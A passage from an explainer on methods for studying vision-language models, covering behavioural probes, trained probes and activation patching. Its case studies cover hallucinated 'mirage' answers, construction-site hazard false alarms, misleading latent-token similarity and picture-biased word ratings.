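So these probes don't reveal a disagreement between answers and activations. They predict a label that itself comes from comparing answers.

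### Are there two kinds of mirage?

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages arise in two ways. In one, which they call textual bias, the model works out an answer from the wording and ignores the picture. In the other, it forms false visual content internally and answers as if it had seen it. If they are right, removing guessable questions from a benchmark would address only textual bias.

Their main evidence is that mirages were easier to decode on VQA-RAD than on the other benchmarks. For Qwen, the linear probe reached 72.0% on VQA-RAD, 57.8% on MMMU-Pro and 57.2% on MedXpertQA. They suggest that VQA-RAD contains mostly false visual content, while the other two mix both kinds, which makes mirages harder for a single probe to decode. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions behind mirage-like answers as needing the picture, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA.

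This leads to a prediction. If mixing is the problem, separating the MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA questions that need the picture from those that don't should make mirages easier to decode. The researchers tried it, and accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. They respond that the questions a person can answer without the picture may not be the ones a VLM can answer without it, so they introduce a measure based on the model's own probabilities:

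$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

Here $a^*$ is the right answer, $Q$ is the question and $Q_\emptyset$ is the empty prompt "What is the answer?" A positive value means the question's text makes the right answer more likely. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. Assuming natural logarithms, the question typically multiplied the probability of the right answer by about 3.3 on MMMU-Pro and cut it by about a third on VQA-RAD.

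A low PHI value is equally consistent with false visual content and textual bias. Suppose a model tends to answer "yes" whenever a question mentions pneumonia. When the correct answer is "no", this bias lowers the probability of that answer, so PHI falls even though the wording alone produced the mirage. VQA-RAD also differs from the other benchmarks in question format, which might affect how easy its mirages are to decode.

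Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and leave causal tests to later work. For one such test, researchers could train probes on real X-rays to recognise particular findings, then apply them when the X-ray is missing, before the model has written anything. If a probe detected a fracture that the model went on to describe, and removing that signal changed the description, this would directly support the idea of false visual content. The timing matters because once the model has written "fracture", its activations will represent a fracture whatever led it to write the word.

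### Changing the activations

In activation patching, a common causal intervention, the tester copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model correctly names the colour of a red square. The tester runs it on a blue square, saves the activations at one layer, and substitutes them while the model processes the red square. If the answer changes to "blue", the copied activations contained something the answer depended on. A tester can also zero out part of the network, steer the model by adding a vector that represents some property, or overwrite activations with an average that no longer identifies the picture, as Yoshida and colleagues did with their diagrams.

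Interventions need controls because damaging a network almost anywhere can alter its answers. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) copied activations from pictures with a different answer and compared the effect with copying from control pictures. Simple properties such as colour and direction were decodable at several layers. In early and middle layers, copying moved the model towards the other picture's answer more often than the controls did, but the effect was less consistent at the last layers tested. Even a perfect probe may not show where to intervene. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the open model Chameleon-7B scored at ceiling in every layer, while the intervention had its largest effect at layer 5.

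An intervention can fail because the tester changed activations in the wrong place. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied how models keep track of the left-to-right order of coloured squares. Exchanging the activations at the squares did not reliably change the answer, because the order was also represented across the background. Exchanging the activations across whole strips of the picture did change it. A tester who had tried only the squares might have concluded that the model didn't use the order.

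The same caution applies to *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026), which found that the middle layers of three VLMs contained answers the models didn't give. Patching those layers had little effect, and the only causal route it found ran through a single attention head in InternVL3. The paper limits its negative finding to standard patching and says a finer method could overturn it.

The model can also recover information that a tester has removed. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that subtracting a concept's vector left an unexpectedly strong internal signal for that concept. The paper attributes this to information from the picture that kept entering through separate connections.

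### Workers and excavators

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, used behavioural probes, trained probes and interventions to find out why VLMs raise so many false alarms about construction sites. The test images are edited photographs of 355 scenes with an excavator. Each scene appears with a worker pasted close to the machine, with the same worker farther away, and with no worker. The model must judge whether the visible worker is near enough to be struck and answer HAZARD or SAFE.

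Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered HAZARD for 84.8% of the near pictures, 76.1% of the far ones and 11.0% of those without a worker. InternVL3.5-8B answered HAZARD for every picture. To understand these answers, Zhou compared the models' scores for the two options. A positive score favours HAZARD.

| | Average score without a worker | Change when a distant worker is added | Further change when the worker is moved close |
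|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B** | −0.79 | +1.48 | +0.62 |
| **InternVL3.5-8B** | +4.77 | +3.26 | +1.03 |

Distance has some effect, since both models gave the near picture the higher score in about three quarters of scenes. But adding a worker anywhere in the picture has two to three times as much effect. It moves Qwen's score from SAFE to HAZARD on average, while InternVL's score is already well into the HAZARD range without a worker. These findings come from changing the picture and reading the output probabilities, without looking at activations.

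The trained probes also show that the models had better information about distance than their answers reflected. Zhou measured the chance that a randomly chosen near picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen far one, where guessing gives 0.5. The models' answer scores reached 0.68 for Qwen and 0.63 for InternVL, while linear probes reached 0.82 and 0.91. Zhou kept both versions of each scene together in either the training set or the test set, so a probe couldn't succeed by remembering the scene.

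Zhou then intervened on Qwen to trace how the information reaches the answer. Swapping the activations at the last prompt position between near and far pictures reversed the difference in their scores, with the largest effect at layer 26 of 28. By that layer, the activations probably contain the answer the model is about to give. The swap may only copy that answer, so it doesn't establish that the model used the distance information the probe found at layer 21.

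More selective interventions had little effect. Turning off the eight attention heads most associated with distance reduced the difference between near and far scores by about 11%, while turning off eight control heads barely changed it. A probe could distinguish Qwen's false alarms from its correct SAFE answers with a score of 0.80, but steering against the direction that separated them raised the share of far pictures correctly answered SAFE by only 0.3 points. Evidently, a tester can decode a property easily and still be unable to control it.

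One intervention did help. Zhou steered Qwen towards SAFE only when the distance probe indicated that the worker was far away. Qwen then answered SAFE for 57.5% of far pictures, up from 21.7%, while its detection of near workers fell from 85.6% to 77.5%. Raising the threshold for HAZARD until Qwen detected the same 77.5% of near workers would have produced SAFE for only 35.5% of far pictures. Because an external probe decided when to steer, the improvement confirms that the activations contain useful information about distance, but not that Qwen normally uses it. The probe alone was also more accurate than the steered model.

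Zhou concludes that the false alarms come mainly from the decision, and that better recognition is unlikely to reduce them. The evidence from the edited pictures supports this fairly well, but on 140 unedited photographs the distance probe scored 0.52, about chance. Those photographs have several workers, varied viewpoints and danger labels based on human judgement. The probe may have learned something specific to the edited scenes, or Qwen may not capture the relevant distances on real sites, in which case better vision would help.

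### When an internal score points the wrong way

Researchers sometimes use an internal measurement in place of accuracy, and *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) gives an example of the risk. Some VLMs learn to produce a few extra vectors, called latent tokens, between reading the picture and answering. Training pushes these vectors to resemble the encoder's vectors for the relevant part of the picture. Developers often treat a high cosine similarity between the two as a sign of good visual reasoning.

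Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B in five versions of this method and tested them on the 191 questions of V\*Bench.

| | Cosine similarity | Accuracy | Change when latent tokens are zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard version** | 0.555 | 70.2% | −2.6 points |
| **Noise added in training** | 0.556 | 71.7% | −2.6 points |
| **Similarity target dropped partway** | 0.464 | 69.6% | −1.1 points |
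| **Two stages** | 0.777 | 57.1% | 0.0 points |
| **Three stages** | 0.769 | 57.1% | +2.1 points |

The correlation between similarity and accuracy is −0.94, which the paper describes as similarity predicting accuracy backwards. With only five versions, this mostly reflects the difference between the two staged versions and the other three. Staging might lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to similarity, and among the other three versions, accuracy rises slightly with similarity. The results still show that a model's latent tokens can match their target much more closely while its answers get much worse.

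The interventions help explain why. Zeroing the latent tokens, adding noise to them or swapping in another question's tokens never changed accuracy by more than 4.2 points, or eight questions, so the models were largely bypassing the vectors that developers use to judge them.

Trained probes support the same conclusion. They recovered the answer 49% to 69% of the time from the activation that produces it, but only 33% to 42% of the time from the latent tokens. Always choosing A would score 37%, since A is the right answer to 71 of the 191 questions, while random guessing among the four options would score 25%. Compared with the 37% baseline, linear probes recovered almost nothing about the answer from the latent tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training instead changed the language model's shared weights, which could affect accuracy even if the latent tokens contributed little.

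### Ratings that pictures make worse

In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) measured answers and activations on the same task. They asked five VLMs to rate how concrete a word is or how easily it brings an image to mind, and compared the ratings with published human ones. Each word was shown with a blank white image, random noise, or a photograph found by searching for the word. The picture shouldn't affect the rating much, because the question is about the word in general.

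The table gives the typical error of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, measured as the root mean square difference from the human rating. The concreteness scale runs from 1 to 5 and the imagery scale from 1 to 7.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error | No picture | Photograph from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| **Imagery, hard-to-picture words** | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| **Imagery, easy-to-picture words** | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| **Imagery, all words** | 1.39 | 1.78 |
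| **Concreteness, abstract words** | 0.77 | 1.07 |
| **Concreteness, concrete words** | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| **Concreteness, all words** | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Photographs generally raised the models' imagery ratings, which worsened them most for words that are hard to picture. People also gave higher ratings when they saw a photograph, but the effect was smaller. A photograph unrelated to the word raised human ratings by 0.05 points relative to a white image, and the models' ratings by 0.30 to 1.65.

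Jiang and colleagues trained probes to recover the human ratings from Qwen's activations. The probes did about as well with white or noisy images as with no image, but worse with photographs. Answers and activations agree for imagery, since photographs made Qwen's ratings less accurate and the human ratings harder to decode. They partly disagree for concreteness, since photographs made the probes worse but slightly reduced Qwen's overall error.

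The probes may have performed worse with photographs for a reason that has little to do with how the model makes its judgement. Every word came with a different photograph, which adds variation to the activations that a white image does not. This variation makes a rating harder to pick out from about 2,000 examples. Jiang and colleagues tested the models' answers with photographs shuffled between words, but did not run the probes in this condition. If shuffled photographs lowered the probes' performance as much as matching ones, the added variation would be enough to explain the drop.

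When Qwen was told that the image might be irrelevant and that it should rate only the word, it made fewer errors on hard-to-picture words. It could therefore judge these words better even with the photograph present. Repeating the probes with this instruction would show whether the ratings also became easier to decode from the activations, or whether the model just made better use of information they already contained.

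### What each method can establish

The three methods support different conclusions, and a null result is weak evidence with all of them.

| | Behavioural probe | Trained probe | Causal intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | Inputs and answers, ideally with output probabilities | Internal activations, and labels for the property | Ability to change activations during a run |
| **Cost** | One run per item and condition, with repeats if answers vary | Saving activations and training classifiers, about 120 GPU-hours for Qwen3-VL-32B in *Mirage Probes* | Extra runs for each layer, position and control |
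| **What a positive result shows** | The change in input affected the answer | A classifier can recover the property from those activations | The changed activations can affect the answer |
| **What a null result shows** | No net effect detected on those items | That classifier couldn't recover the property there | That change had no detectable effect, though the model may use another route |
| **Typical error** | Blaming vision for an effect of wording, knowledge or inference | Assuming that the model uses whatever the classifier recovers | Mistaking general damage, or a copied answer, for the mechanism under study |

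To claim that a model has information but fails to use it, a researcher needs a wrong answer, an accurate probe that also works on new kinds of pictures, and interventions that show where the information stops affecting the answer. Zhou's experiment comes closest to meeting these requirements, but its distance probe failed on ordinary photographs.

Outsiders can usually test closed models only by their behaviour. Open models can suggest explanations for that behaviour, but even two open models of similar size may fail differently. For example, removing the worker stopped most of Qwen's false alarms but none of InternVL's.

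A tester could still show a closed model Zhou's three versions of each scene and count how often it answers HAZARD. For a model like Qwen, the count would show how much the worker's presence affects the answer. For a model like InternVL, which answered HAZARD every time, distance would seem to have no effect, because it changes only the output probabilities.
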